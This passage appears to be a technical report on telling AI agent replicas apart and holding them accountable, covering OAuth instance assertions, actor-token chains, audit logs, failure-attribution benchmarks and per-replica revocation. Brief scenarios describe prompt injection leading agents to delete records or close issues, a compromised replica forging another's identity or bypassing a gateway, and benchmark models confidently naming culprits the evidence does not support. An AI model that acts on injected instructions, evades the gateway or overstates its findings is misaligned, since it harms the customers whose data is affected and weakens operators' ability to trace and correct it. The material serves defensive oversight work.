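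Neither method is complete, because if agent-2 generates a request identifier just before the snapshot and uses it just after, both copies will send the same identifier. Lambda can largely avoid this because it controls when a virtual machine receives work and can hold back requests until every program has responded to the change. An agent that works continuously for hours has no natural pause, so the platform would have to create one.

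Restoring a single copy from an old snapshot can also cause trouble. Suppose agent-2 uses a one-time approval to refund a customer, and then its machine crashes. The platform restores a snapshot from before the refund, so agent-2 again holds an approval it has already used. If the payment service doesn't record used approvals, agent-2 may pay the refund twice.

*ACRFence* (2026) proposes to catch this with a proxy that logs every irreversible action. After a restore, a language model compares each new action with the log. If the action matches an earlier one, the proxy returns the earlier result without repeating the action. If it differs, for example in who receives the money, the proxy blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch. The proxy also warns the agent if it is about to reuse a spent credential. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), the evidence for such attacks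 consists of a proof of concept and a survey of reported software issues, so it is unclear how often they happen.

### Dividing permissions after a fork or rollback

Sometimes a company copies an agent on purpose, for example to try two versions of it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, ask what should happen to the original's permissions. They are mainly concerned with agents that rewrite their own code, but the same problem arises for any agent that a company copies.

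Suppose an agent is allowed to spend 100 units, and the company forks it into two versions. If each version inherits the full permission, together they can spend 200 units. Giving each version its own token doesn't prevent this, because both tokens are valid and neither version exceeds its limit.

Zhu and Wang's solution is a central ledger that records every version, its parent and what it may still spend. All important actions have to pass through a gateway that consults the ledger. The rules are:

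- When a new version replaces an old one, the ledger deactivates the old version and activates the new one in a single step, so they can never both act.
- When an agent forks, its versions divide what is left. If the original has spent 25 of its 100 units, their budgets can add up to at most 75. A permission that only one agent may hold goes to one of them.
- When someone rolls an agent back to earlier code, the result counts as a new version with a new identity. It doesn't get back anything that the agent has already spent.
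- When an operator revokes a version, its descendants lose their permissions too. A descendant that was offline at the time finds this out at its next request.

The authors wrote 32 test cases, of which 14 should succeed and 18 should fail, and compared their ledger with four simpler rules.

| Rule | Correct decisions out of 32 | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any session that is still active | 14 | Allowed all 18 violations |
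| Require a new approval after any change | 18 | Blocked all 14 legitimate cases |
| Check each new version against its parent's limits | 29 | Missed copied permissions and two violations involving inherited permissions |
| Revoke permissions along the chain of delegation | 23 | Missed nine cases, including some forks and rollbacks |
| Zhu and Wang's ledger | 32 | None |

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the same researchers designed both the cases and the ledger, and the four alternatives are simplified rules, not real products. The third of these rules scored 29, which is almost as high. A more informative test interrupted the ledger at 16 points while it was replacing one version with another, and the ledger recovered every time with exactly one version active.

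The prototype doesn't authenticate callers or check that they hold a key. A thief who presented agent-2's identity could therefore spend agent-2's budget, and so could a second copy restored from the same snapshot. The ledger keeps one balance for that identity, so the two copies together couldn't spend more than agent-2's limit, but the ledger wouldn't show which copy had spent what.

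## How can an outside service tell which instance is calling?

Inside its own systems, a company can tell replicas apart with Kubernetes' records, a gateway's log or a ledger like Zhu and Wang's. An outside service has only the request and the token, and the token usually names the application and perhaps a user.

An agent platform registers only once with the outside service's authorization server, receives one `client_id`, and then runs a separate instance for each session or task. If 3,000 sessions are open, all 3,000 reach the service under that `client_id`. The token identifies the user, so the service can distinguish sessions that work for different users, but not two sessions that both work for Alice or two that work for the platform itself. If one of Alice's sessions gets stuck in a loop, the service has to slow down all of her sessions or the whole platform.

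The problem of telling instances apart predates AI agents. In *Client Instances Are Actors, Not New Clients*, McGuinness gives the example of Slack, where one app's `client_id` can cover installations in thousands of workspaces. Slack tells them apart with its own identifiers, and Microsoft uses device identifiers and other signals to distinguish copies of Office. These methods work within one vendor's products, but another company's service can't rely on them because they have no common format.

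### Early attempts in 2010 and 2013

Richer (2010) proposed a partial solution in *OAuth Client Instance Extension*, while OAuth 2.0 was still a draft. Suppose a user installs the same application on a laptop and a desktop, and later wants to withdraw the laptop's access. Both copies have the same `client_id`, so the user can't tell which approval belongs to which copy. Richer suggested that each copy could send a short name and a longer description when it asks for approval. The authorization server would store both and show them to the user next to the application's name.

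The application writes these labels itself, so agent-2 could use one to identify itself, but agent-3 could also send the name "agent-2". Richer therefore required servers to tell users that nobody had verified the labels, and ruled out using them in place of a credential. The labels were also meant for the user who approves access, and the extension did not add them to the tokens that services receive.

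In 2013, the IETF's OAuth working group discussed instances again while reviewing a draft on dynamic registration, which lets a program register itself. In the thread *Client Instances of An Application*, Derek Atkins, a chair of the group speaking as a security specialist, preferred that each instance get its own identifier and a locally stored secret. Another participant objected that the server could then no longer identify which copies ran the same software. The 2015 standard by Richer, Jones and colleagues left the choice open but added an optional `software_id` field, which is the same for all copies of a program.

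### Why not register every instance?

Atkins's preference makes sense for a phone application, which may keep its registration for years, but agents often run for much less time. McGuinness estimates that 1,000 agents that each launch five short-lived sub-agents a day would need about 1.8 million registrations a year (1,000 × 5 × 365 = 1,825,000). The rate of five sub-agents a day is an assumption.

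The number works out at about 3.5 registrations a minute, which an ordinary server can easily handle. The total grows if the agents use many outside services, because each sub-agent has to register with every authorization server it needs. Someone also has to delete the old entries.

Permissions are a bigger problem. Alice approves an assistant once, as an application. If each session were a separate client, the server would have to ask Alice again for every session, or follow some rule that connects the new client to the one she approved. Similarly, an outside service that had decided to trust the assistant would receive requests from thousands of clients with no visible connection to the assistant. McGuinness therefore wants to keep one registration for the application and name the instance in a different part of the token.

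### How an instance proves which one it is

McGuinness made this proposal in two IETF drafts. The Client Instance Assertion covers programs in general, and the AI Agent Instance Profile adds rules for agents. Both rely on an attester, the trusted system that names instances. The general draft calls this system an instance issuer.

McGuinness illustrates the profile with Alice, who asks an AI assistant to sort the issues in a project tracker. The tracker belongs to another company, and the assistant reaches it through a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI agents to tools. The platform that runs the assistant registers once and lists the attesters it trusts. Its registration looks roughly like this:

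```
{
  "client_id": "https://agents.example.com/assistant",
  "instance_issuers": [
    {
      "issuer": "https://attester.agents.example.com",
      "jwks_uri": ".../jwks.json"
    }
  ],
  "ai_agent_instance_profile": true
}
```

The `jwks_uri` is the address of the attester's public keys. The platform can also restrict each attester, for example to SPIFFE names that begin with a particular path. The rest of the process is as follows:

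1. Alice approves the assistant. The authorization server gives the platform a code that it can exchange once for a token.
2. The platform starts a session called sess-9f2c and gives it its own key pair.
3. The attester signs an assertion, a small JWT that names the session, the platform's `client_id` and the thumbprint of the session's public key. In the example, it expires after five minutes.
4. The session sends the code and the assertion to the authorization server, along with the platform's own credential and a DPoP proof signed with the session's key.
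5. The server looks up the attester in the platform's registration and verifies the signature on the assertion. It checks that the assertion is meant for this server, has not expired and names the right client. It also checks that the key in the proof matches the thumbprint in the assertion.
6. The server checks that nobody has used this assertion before, and issues an access token that lasts 30 minutes.

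Shortened, the assertion in step 3 contains:

```
{
  "iss": "https://attester.agents.example.com",
  "sub": ".../instances/sess-9f2c",
  "aud": "https://as.example.com",
  "client_id": "https://agents.example.com/assistant",
  "iat": 1770000000,
  "exp": 1770000300,
  "jti": "ag-1a2b3c",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcOCORZ..." }
}
```

McGuinness has the server check the client and the key before it checks whether the `jti` has already been used. If the server recorded the `jti` as used first, an attacker with a copy of the assertion could send it before the real session did. The attacker's request would fail, but the server would then reject the real session's request as a repeat.

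Alice's approval covers the whole assistant, including every session that the listed attesters vouch for. A platform can tie the approval more closely to one session by sending the thumbprint of that session's key when it asks for approval. The server then accepts the code only from a session that holds that key.

An instance could try to avoid identification by leaving out the assertion. To prevent this, the `ai_agent_instance_profile` setting requires the server to reject most token requests from that client that don't include one. The setting works only if the server supports the profile. OAuth lets servers ignore parameters they don't recognise, so an older server might discard the assertion and issue an ordinary token. McGuinness advises clients to check first whether the server lists support for the proposal.

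A platform that launches 1.8 million sub-agents a year still needs at least 1.8 million assertions if each sub-agent gets its own token. But the assertions expire within minutes, and the authorization server doesn't have to keep a client registration for each sub-agent.

### Where the instance's name appears

The tracker never receives the assertion. It receives the access token, which contains the instance's name:

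```
{
  "iss": "https://as.example.com",
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://attester.agents.example.com",
    "sub": ".../instances/sess-9f2c"
  },
  "client_id": "https://agents.example.com/assistant",
  "aud": "https://mcp.example.org",
  "scope": "projects.read issues.write",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcOCORZ..." }
}
```

The `act` (actor) claim identifies who is acting for the person in `sub`. In this token, sess-9f2c is acting for Alice and may read projects and change issues. The full token also marks the actor as an AI agent, so the tracker can ask for human confirmation before the agent does something destructive. The tracker can also set a rate limit for each session, so that if sess-9f2c gets stuck in a loop, Alice's other sessions can carry on.

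The support agent in the earlier examples works for the company, with no user involved, so the instance's name goes into `sub` and the token has no `act` claim. In an ordinary token, `sub` would be the same for all five replicas. The table shows where the names go, including in a token for a sub-agent.

| Who is calling | `sub` | `act.sub` |
|---|---|---|
| Session sess-9f2c, for Alice | Alice | sess-9f2c |
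| Replica agent-2, with no user | agent-2's instance identifier | None |
| A sub-agent of sess-9f2c, for Alice | Alice | The sub-agent, with sess-9f2c nested inside |

The authorization server chooses between these forms by the type of token request, not by comparing the names in the request. McGuinness worries that an attacker might otherwise trick the server into removing a user's name and treating the instance as the principal, possibly with more permissions.

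When an instance acts for a user, `act.iss` identifies the attester that named it, but when the instance acts for itself, the standard claims don't include the attester. If a platform uses two attesters and each names an instance "worker-7", the service can't tell those instances apart when they act for themselves. The platform has to prevent this, for example by giving each attester its own name prefix.

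The June 2026 version of the Client Instance Assertion forbids plain bearer tokens, so every token must use DPoP or a certificate. McGuinness allowed bearer tokens in the first version. The June draft advises companies that can't deploy either method to postpone adoption. A company that wants instance names in its tokens but doesn't want to manage keys therefore can't use this proposal.

Under the proposal, each refresh token works only with the key of the instance that received it, so two replicas can't accidentally use the same one. But if sess-9f2c crashes overnight, its replacement can't use the old refresh token and needs a new grant, which may mean waiting until Alice approves access again. Even without a crash, sess-9f2c needs new tokens if the platform moves it to another machine and changes its key, though its name stays the same.

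### When an agent launches a sub-agent

Suppose sess-9f2c uses a second agent to summarise a long issue thread. If it shared its own token and key with the sub-agent, the tracker would identify both as sess-9f2c, and the sub-agent could change issues even though it only needs to read them.

Token exchange, which the IETF standardised as RFC 8693 in 2020, is an alternative. A program sends a token it already has to the authorization server and receives a different one, often for another service or with narrower permissions. The subject token in the request identifies the party on whose behalf the new token will be used, and an optional actor token identifies the party that will use it.

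In McGuinness's example, the platform starts a sub-agent called sess-a114, which runs a smaller model and has its own key and assertion. The sub-agent sends sess-9f2c's access token as the subject token and its own assertion as the actor token. The server returns a token with these claims, among others:

```
{
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": ".../instances/sess-a114",
    "act": {
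      "sub": ".../instances/sess-9f2c"
    }
  },
  "client_id": "https://agents.example.com/assistant",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "QrS...XyZ" },
  "scope": "projects.read"
}
```

The chain, read inwards from the outer `act`, is sess-a114 acting for sess-9f2c, which is acting for Alice. The token works only with sess-a114's key. The sub-agent also has a copy of its parent's token, but can't use it at the tracker without the parent's key.

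The scope no longer includes `issues.write`, so if the thread contains a hidden instruction to close every issue and sess-a114 follows it, the tracker will refuse the request. The chain of names only helps the tracker identify the sub-agent that tried.

RFC 8693 allows a chain of actors. The profile also requires that the server add an agent to the chain only after that agent has presented evidence from an attester. The server must keep the earlier names, so a compromised agent can't remove itself from the record by launching sub-agents. Each server must also set a maximum chain length.

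The support agent has no user at the end of its chain, so if agent-2 launches a sub-agent, the new token has agent-2's instance in `sub` and the sub-agent in `act.sub`.

A chain includes only the instances recorded in the requests that produced it. If sess-9f2c changes an issue because of a mistake in sess-a114's summary, or makes a call because that sub-agent asked it to, the tracker receives only sess-9f2c's name. A chain that began at another company's authorization server may also contain names that no attester checked. The tracker can verify only that the caller holds sess-a114's key, so it has to rely on the authorization server for the earlier names.

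Each token exchange requires a request to the authorization server, usually after one to the attester. Macaroons and Prakash's AIP avoid these requests, but token exchange lets the server refuse a sub-agent before it has a token.

### What the service has to take on trust

The authorization server can't detect when an attester gives several instances the same name, and it can't verify that a session exists or belongs to the platform. If the attester signs an assertion for a program that isn't part of the assistant, the server will accept it.

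How much this matters depends on who runs the attester. McGuinness expects that it will usually be the platform, so the names in the tokens will come from the platform's records. These are probably enough when the tracker wants to report a faulty session and the platform wants to fix it. They are weaker evidence if the two companies dispute which session caused a loss, because the platform controls them. An attester can also use evidence from secure hardware about the environment an agent runs in, or an independent party can run the attester. A company that runs its agents on someone else's platform might choose an independent attester.

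Agents on users' own computers are harder to verify. The attester can confirm that someone logged in to Alice's account and presented a key, but not that Alice's laptop is free of malware. Anyone with Alice's login could start new sessions and get valid names for them.

An attacker who breaks into an attester can create valid names for instances that don't exist. To get tokens, the attacker normally also needs the platform's credential, but this is little protection if the platform keeps that credential in the same place as the attester's key. In an optional mode of the general draft, the assertion replaces the platform's credential, so breaking into any listed attester is enough to get tokens. Someone who can edit the platform's registration can add an attester of their own, so McGuinness recommends strict controls on such changes.

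The list of attesters is least reliable when clients register themselves automatically with a server that has never dealt with them. A malicious client can list an attester it runs itself. This doesn't let it impersonate other clients, but its instance names are then no more reliable than the labels Richer proposed in 2010. McGuinness expects servers to keep their own lists of recognised attesters for this case.

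Suppose a vendor runs agents for two firms under one `client_id`, and each firm has its own attester. If the vendor hasn't restricted the names each attester may use, someone who breaks into the first firm's attester can forge assertions naming the second firm's instances. McGuinness recommends a separate `client_id` for each customer that needs isolation. This is much easier to manage than one for each instance, because the number of registrations grows with the number of customers. A vendor that can't separate customers this way should at least limit each attester to one customer's names.

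The service also learns more about the platform than before. An instance's name can reveal the name of a cluster or user if the attester includes it. McGuinness therefore recommends names that don't contain such details.

### The status of the proposal

Both of McGuinness's drafts are individual submissions, which anyone can make to the IETF, and neither is a standard:

- On 5 May 2026, McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertions using Actor Tokens*, published the first version of the general draft.
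- On 24 June, the second version followed under the title *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion*.
- On 4 July, McGuinness published the first version of the AI Agent Instance Profile, which expires on 5 January 2027 unless there is a new version.

The IETF's document tracker now lists McGuinness's general draft as expired and replaced by `draft-mcguinness-oauth-client-instance-id`. The July profile still refers to the June text for most of its rules, including the ban on bearer tokens and the handling of refresh tokens, so developers trying the proposal should check these rules against the replacement.

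The design had already changed between May and June. The first version sent the assertion as an actor token in every kind of request. McGuinness invited comments on this choice because "actor" suggests someone who acts for another party, which doesn't describe an instance working for itself. The June version sends the assertion in a separate parameter, `client_instance_assertion`, and keeps the actor token only for token exchange.

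A related draft, *OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026), is further along. The OAuth working group has adopted it, and it reached its ninth revision in May 2026. It describes how an instance can prove to a server that it is a genuine copy of a client. The attester doesn't learn which server the instance is contacting, whereas an assertion under McGuinness's general draft names the authorization server. But McGuinness points out that the attestation draft identifies an instance only by its key and doesn't define how to name the instance in an access token. The July profile can use these attestations as evidence and add the name. The authorization server then decides which attesters to trust, and the platform has to agree on the list with it in advance.

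Neither of McGuinness's drafts reports an implementation. To use the proposal, a platform needs an attester, an authorization server that checks the assertions, and outside services that read the `act` claim and verify keys. The platform can build the attester itself, but usually can't change the other two. Until they support the proposal, the platform and a service can agree on a request header that contains the instance's name. Like Richer's labels, this helps both companies trace an honest mistake, but a compromised instance could put another instance's name in the header.

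## How far can logs prove which replica acted?

Putting a replica's name in its token helps an investigation only if the systems that receive the token record the name. Suppose a log entry shows that agent-2's token was used to delete customer 4417's record. Staff might conclude that someone used agent-2's token, that agent-2 sent the request, or that agent-2 was at fault. Each conclusion needs more evidence than the one before.

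### What each entry should record

A useful entry for the deletion has nine fields:

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Service | support-agent | Which program acted? |
| Ordinal | agent-2 | Which place in the set did it hold? |
| Instance identifier | 7d1e (start of the Pod's UID) | Which running copy held that place at the time? |
| Token identifier | b3f09a6e | Which credential should staff revoke, and what else did its holder do? |
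| User represented | none | For whom did it act? |
| Action | DELETE | What did it try to do? |
| Target | /customers/4417 | What did it try to do it to? |
| Result | 204 (success) | Did it work? |
| Time | 14:02:11.020 UTC | When did it happen, and in what order? |

If a request has no user, writing "none" in the user field is better than leaving the field out, because an investigator can't otherwise tell whether there was no user or the system lost the name. Refused requests also need entries, because staff will want to know if a replica has tried 50 forbidden deletions, even if it has done no damage yet.

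The log entry should never contain the token. Companies copy their logs to search tools and backups, and anyone who can read one of those copies could act as agent-2 until the token expires. A signed token's `jti` is safe to log because no service accepts it as a credential. For an opaque token, the system can log a SHA-256 hash. Kubernetes logs hashes for certificates, as a sample event in *Kubernetes Audit Logs*, a guide from the security company Sekoia.io, shows. If staff find a leaked token on a public website, they can hash it and search the logs for every request that used it.

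### One deletion in three logs

Suppose another company runs the records service, which accepts a single API key that only the gateway holds. When agent-2 sends its deletion, the gateway checks agent-2's token, swaps in the API key and forwards the request. It also generates a request identifier, r-58c1, which it sends to the records service in a header and returns to agent-2 with the response. The three logs then contain:

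```
Agent-2's own log
14:02:10.870  read message m-3381
14:02:11.094  r-58c1  delete_record(4417)  ok

The gateway's log
14:02:11.020  r-58c1  agent-2  7d1e  jti=b3f09a6e
              DELETE /customers/4417  204

The records service's log
14:02:11.047  r-58c1  key=gateway  DELETE /customers/4417  204
```

The records service's log lists the gateway as the caller for all five replicas. The staff take r-58c1 from that log and look it up in the gateway's log, which leads them to agent-2 and Pod 7d1e. They then find r-58c1 in agent-2's log and see that agent-2 had just read message m-3381.

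The trace can break in several places:

- If the records service discards the identifier, the staff have to match entries by time and target. This usually works for a deletion, because few replicas will delete the same record. It works badly for common requests. If the gateway forwards ten similar lookups a second and the two clocks may differ by up to two seconds, about 40 gateway entries could match. Many services return a request identifier of their own, which the gateway can log instead.
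- If the gateway doesn't log the replica, the staff know only that one of the five sent the request.
- If agent-2's own log is missing, they know which replica's token the gateway received, but not what that replica had read beforehand.
- If agent-2 gets hold of the API key and bypasses the gateway, the gateway has no entry at all. A deletion in the service's log with no partner in the gateway's log reveals the bypass, but not who was responsible.

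The sample log line in mostlydev's documentation for cllama has no request identifier, so an operator could match it with the model provider's records only by the time, the model and the number of language-model tokens. Pinniped, login software for Kubernetes clusters, logs certain requests with the same `auditID` that appears in the cluster's audit log, so an investigator can match the entries directly.

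The gateway should generate the identifier, because a faulty agent-2 could otherwise reuse one of agent-3's. The two logs can also record different results for the same request. If the connection fails just after the service deletes the record, the gateway will log an error and the service will log a success. The service's log is better evidence of what happened to the record, though the gateway's is better for identifying which replica sent the request.

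### Identifiers in Kubernetes, CloudTrail and OpenTelemetry

Kubernetes keeps an audit log of requests to its API server. The username in this log is the service account, so it is the same for all five replicas. The details that distinguish the replicas are in a separate part of the entry. In an example from Kubernetes, this part contains the Pod's name and UID, the machine's name and a credential identifier.

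Kubernetes' *KEP-4193*, the design document for this identifier, explains how an administrator can use it to trace a token. The API server gives each token a random `jti`, which it records as `issued-credential-id` when it issues the token and as `credential-id` whenever someone uses the token. An administrator who notices a strange request can search for the `issued-credential-id` that matches its `credential-id` and find out who requested the token. For agent-2's ordinary token, this would be the kubelet on its machine. The feature became stable in Kubernetes 1.32.

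This audit log doesn't cover requests to other services, so it wouldn't contain the deletion. But if a records service sends agent-2's token to the API server to be checked, the reply includes the Pod's name, UID and credential identifier, which the service can write to its own log.

On Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, a program can get temporary credentials by assuming a role, which is a named set of permissions. The five replicas can assume the same role under different session names, and CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records the session name with each action:

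```
"arn": "arn:aws:sts::123456789012:assumed-role/SupportAgent/agent-2"
```

If agent-2 uses this role to assume a second one, it can choose a new session name. The source identity, a second label described in AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, avoids this problem because nobody can change it during the session and it carries over to the next role. It can have up to 64 characters, enough for an ordinal and a full Pod UID. It can't hold the identifiers McGuinness recommends, which look like web addresses, because AWS doesn't allow colons or slashes.

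AWS doesn't verify the source identity, so if agent-2 sets its own, it can call itself agent-3. The company can prevent this by using a policy that lets each caller set only its own name, or by having its login system write the name into the token that agent-2 exchanges for AWS credentials. CloudTrail omits the source identity when an AWS service acts on someone's behalf.

OpenTelemetry is a vendor-neutral framework for collecting logs, measurements and traces from running programs. Its conventions include `service.name`, which would be "support-agent" for all five replicas, and `service.instance.id`, which must be different for each running copy. The instance ID can be a Pod's UID or a random value generated at startup.

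| Identifier | Who sets it | Can a faulty replica give a false one? |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes Pod name, UID and credential identifier | The API server | No, unless it has another replica's token |
| AWS session name or source identity | Whoever assumes the role | Yes, unless a policy or login system restricts it |
| OpenTelemetry `service.instance.id` | The program or its configuration | Yes |

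Like a name in a request header, the OpenTelemetry identifier helps with ordinary faults but not with a replica that an attacker controls.

### Who could alter the logs

Agent-2 writes its own log, so an attacker who controls agent-2 can omit or invent entries. If agent-2 can edit the log file, the attacker can also remove old entries. Sending each entry immediately to a separate system, where agent-2 can add entries but not change them, protects the entries written before the attack.

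The gateway's administrators can alter its log, and the company that runs the records service controls the third log. When the gateway's and the service's logs agree, they are stronger evidence than either alone, because someone would have to alter both in the same way to falsify what they both record. But only the gateway's log names the replica, so an administrator could change "agent-2" to "agent-3" there without creating a conflict with the service's log.

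A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Each hash covers the new entry and the previous hash:

```
H1 = SHA-256(entry 1)
H2 = SHA-256(H1 + entry 2)
H3 = SHA-256(H2 + entry 3)
```

If the administrator edits entry 1, H1 and every later hash change. The administrator could recompute the whole chain, so someone else has to keep a copy of the latest hash, or sign it with a key that the administrator can't use. CloudTrail offers a version of this, in which AWS delivers a signed file of hashes every hour.

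Signatures and append-only storage protect a log entry only after the gateway has written it. If a bug made the gateway confuse two replicas' tokens, these protections would preserve the wrong name. They also can't show a request that the gateway never logged, although the records service's log might.

### The Horton protocol

The idea of giving each user of a service a separate credential to show who is responsible for an action is much older than AI agents. Miller, Donnelley and Karp (2007) applied it to capabilities in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies an object in a computer system and, like a bearer token, gives any holder access. Critics had objected that capability systems could not record who was to blame for an action.

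The authors' answer was a protocol called Horton. Suppose Alice can edit a wiki page that Carol runs, and wants Bob to be able to edit it too:

1. Alice asks Carol to create access for Bob instead of passing on her own.
2. Carol creates a new access point for the page and labels it with Bob's name. She will hold Bob responsible for whatever arrives through it.
3. Carol seals the new access so that only Bob can open it, and gives it to Alice to pass on. If Alice could open it, she could vandalise the page and Carol would blame Bob.
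4. Bob opens it in an exchange that only Carol can complete. Without this step, Alice could give Bob a fake, and Bob would blame Carol when it didn't work.

If Bob vandalises the page, Carol can shut off his access without affecting Alice's. Alice could ignore the protocol and share her own access with Bob, but Carol would then hold her responsible for what he did. A company that gives five replicas one token is in the same position as Alice would be, since the records service can hold only the token's owner responsible.

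Carol may not know whether Bob is a separate person or another name for Alice. Miller and colleagues let her blame Bob instead of Alice only after she learns that they are independent. One company runs all five replicas, so they are not independent in this sense. An outside service can limit or block a single replica by name, but it can reasonably hold the company responsible for all five.

### Why the replica that acted may not be at fault

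In Horton, the purpose of assigning blame is to decide whose access to suspend. The staff also want to stop the deletions from happening again, so they need to know what caused them.

A valid token in the gateway's log entry for request r-58c1 shows only that someone used agent-2's token, which may have been stolen. If the request also appears in agent-2's own log, agent-2 probably sent it. If it doesn't, either someone has copied the token or agent-2's log is incomplete.

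Even if agent-2 certainly sent the request, the cause may lie elsewhere:

- Message m-3381 may have contained hidden instructions to delete the records, an attack called prompt injection. Agent-3 might have done the same if it had received the message.
- Another agent may have told agent-2 that these customers had closed their accounts. Agent-2 then did its job correctly with false information.
- The language model may tend to misread a certain kind of request. All five replicas use that model, and agent-2 was just the first to receive such a request.

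In all three cases the logs correctly identify agent-2, but restarting or replacing it does not fix the problem. The staff have to block the message, correct the other agent or change the model's instructions.

### How well can anyone find the cause from a log?

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether a language model can read the log of a failed task and name the agent and step responsible. The logs come from teams of AI agents. In each one, experts marked the decisive error, which is the earliest step that would have led to success if the agent had got it right. The logs already show which agent took each step, so the benchmark measures how hard it is to find the fault when identity is not in doubt.

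Zhang and colleagues tried giving the model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose the half that contained the error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with newer ones, including CHIEF, which maps how the steps depend on each other, and EMFA, which the paper introduces. The figures are percentages of correct answers on 58 logs from a hand-built system and 126 from automatically built ones.

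| Method | Agent, hand-built | Step, hand-built | Agent, automatic | Step, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Whole log at once (2025) | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| One step at a time (2025) | 34.3 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| Repeated halving (2025) | 36.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 16.6 |
| CHIEF (2026) | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA (2026) | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

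On the automatically built systems, all three 2025 methods found the right step less often than random choice. EMFA does much better. It starts from the failure, works backwards through the information each step used, and picks up to four suspect steps. A language model then judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. EMFA still picks the wrong step in at least half of the logs. On the hand-built system, it beats CHIEF by only 3.45 percentage points, which is two of the 58 logs.

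Liao and colleagues got these results with GPT-4o, an old model. Three newer open-weight models did worse with the same method, perhaps because the prompts suited GPT-4o. The strongest current models might do better.

A judge that can run code may also do better than one that only reads. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system that runs tests to investigate failed software tasks and decide whether the agent or the task was at fault. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with human annotators was 0.833, compared with 0.929 among the humans. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's mistakes to the task.

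Tracing a failure to its origin also depends on what the log records. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested five language models on 312 generated records of agents at work, 216 of them with a planted error. With complete records, the models found the step where the error began in 34% to 97% of cases. When the records kept only generic fields that fit OpenTelemetry's conventions, such as names, tools and statuses, the models still detected almost every failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time. They nearly always chose the step where the damage became visible.

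The nine fields above describe the deletion well, but not the decision that led to it. When Zhu and Pu removed only the content of the agents' decisions, the models never found the origin. To look for a cause, the company therefore also has to keep what agent-2 read and decided, which means storing and protecting customers' messages.

Zhu and Pu also created pairs of records that looked identical to the models but had different origins, so the only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. In the more detailed of these pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a culprit every time, GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5%. When the models were told to rule out other explanations first, the rate fell to 38.9% for GPT-5.5 and zero for Claude Opus 5, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max still named a culprit every time. Staff who ask a model to investigate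 a deletion shouldn't treat a confident answer as evidence that the log supports that answer.

### Running the agent again

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that nobody can separate a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished log. Even if agent-2 read m-3381 just before the deletions, the message may not have caused them. The paper proposes that investigators restore the agent to its state before the failure, change only the suspected cause, and let it continue. The staff would restore agent-2 and a test copy of the records to their state at 14:02:10, remove the message, and see whether agent-2 still deletes anything.

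The benchmark *Who&When Pro* uses a similar method to create failures with a known cause. It replays successful runs up to some point and then injects one error, which produced 12,326 failed runs. It kept a run only if the error turned success into failure, according to *ReCast* (2026).

A snapshot can fail to restore an agent exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test program that used no language model and whose tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the program's position in its series of random numbers. Once they included it, all 24 matched the original run. Investigators should therefore first rerun the agent with nothing changed and compare it with the original. The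 differences never changed the final result in these tests, so it is unclear how much they would matter for a real agent.

Exact replay may be impossible when the model runs on a provider's servers, because the same input can produce different outputs. The staff then have to compare many runs. If the message leads agent-2 to delete records 30% of the time, there is about a 17% chance (0.7^5) that five test runs would show no deletions. With 20 runs, the chance is below 0.1%. If agent-2 deletes records in 12 of 40 runs with the message and in none of 40 without it, the message is very probably the cause. The staff can then repeat the test with agent-3's configuration to see whether the other replicas would do the same.

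## How quickly can one replica be cut off while the others keep working?

The staff need to stop agent-2 within minutes, though finding out why it deleted the records can take days. How quickly they can stop it depends largely on how often the records service checks whether a token is still valid.

### Ways to cut off one replica

If the replicas call outside services through a gateway, the staff can delete agent-2's token from the gateway's records. A gateway that looks up the token for every request will refuse agent-2's next request. This cuts agent-2 off from everything behind the gateway, but not from services it can reach directly.

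Without a gateway, staff can revoke the token at the authorization server. OAuth's revocation standard, RFC 7009, lets a client do this with a request that must contain the token itself. A well-kept log contains only the token's `jti` or a hash. The standard doesn't define a way to revoke a token by its `jti`, so staff working from the log need a server that has its own command for this.

A records service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. To check for revocation, the service can use introspection, defined in RFC 7662. It sends the token to the authorization server, and the reply contains either `"active": true` or `"active": false`. This adds a network request to every call unless the service reuses recent answers. Without introspection, the staff have to wait for the token to expire and make sure that agent-2 can't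 get another one.

Agent-2 may also hold several tokens, such as one for each service, and the staff may not know about all of them. McGuinness's June 2026 draft therefore recommends that authorization servers be able to block an instance by its issuer and subject, meaning the attester that named it and the name itself. For agent-2, the pair might be:

```
issuer:   https://attester.example.com
subject:  https://attester.example.com/instances/7d1e
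```

The block cancels every active token for that pair, along with any refresh tokens tied to the instance. It also stops the server from issuing new tokens until some condition is met, such as the platform removing the instance. The other four replicas keep working because they have different subjects. The draft doesn't standardise the command that triggers the block, so each authorization server needs its own.

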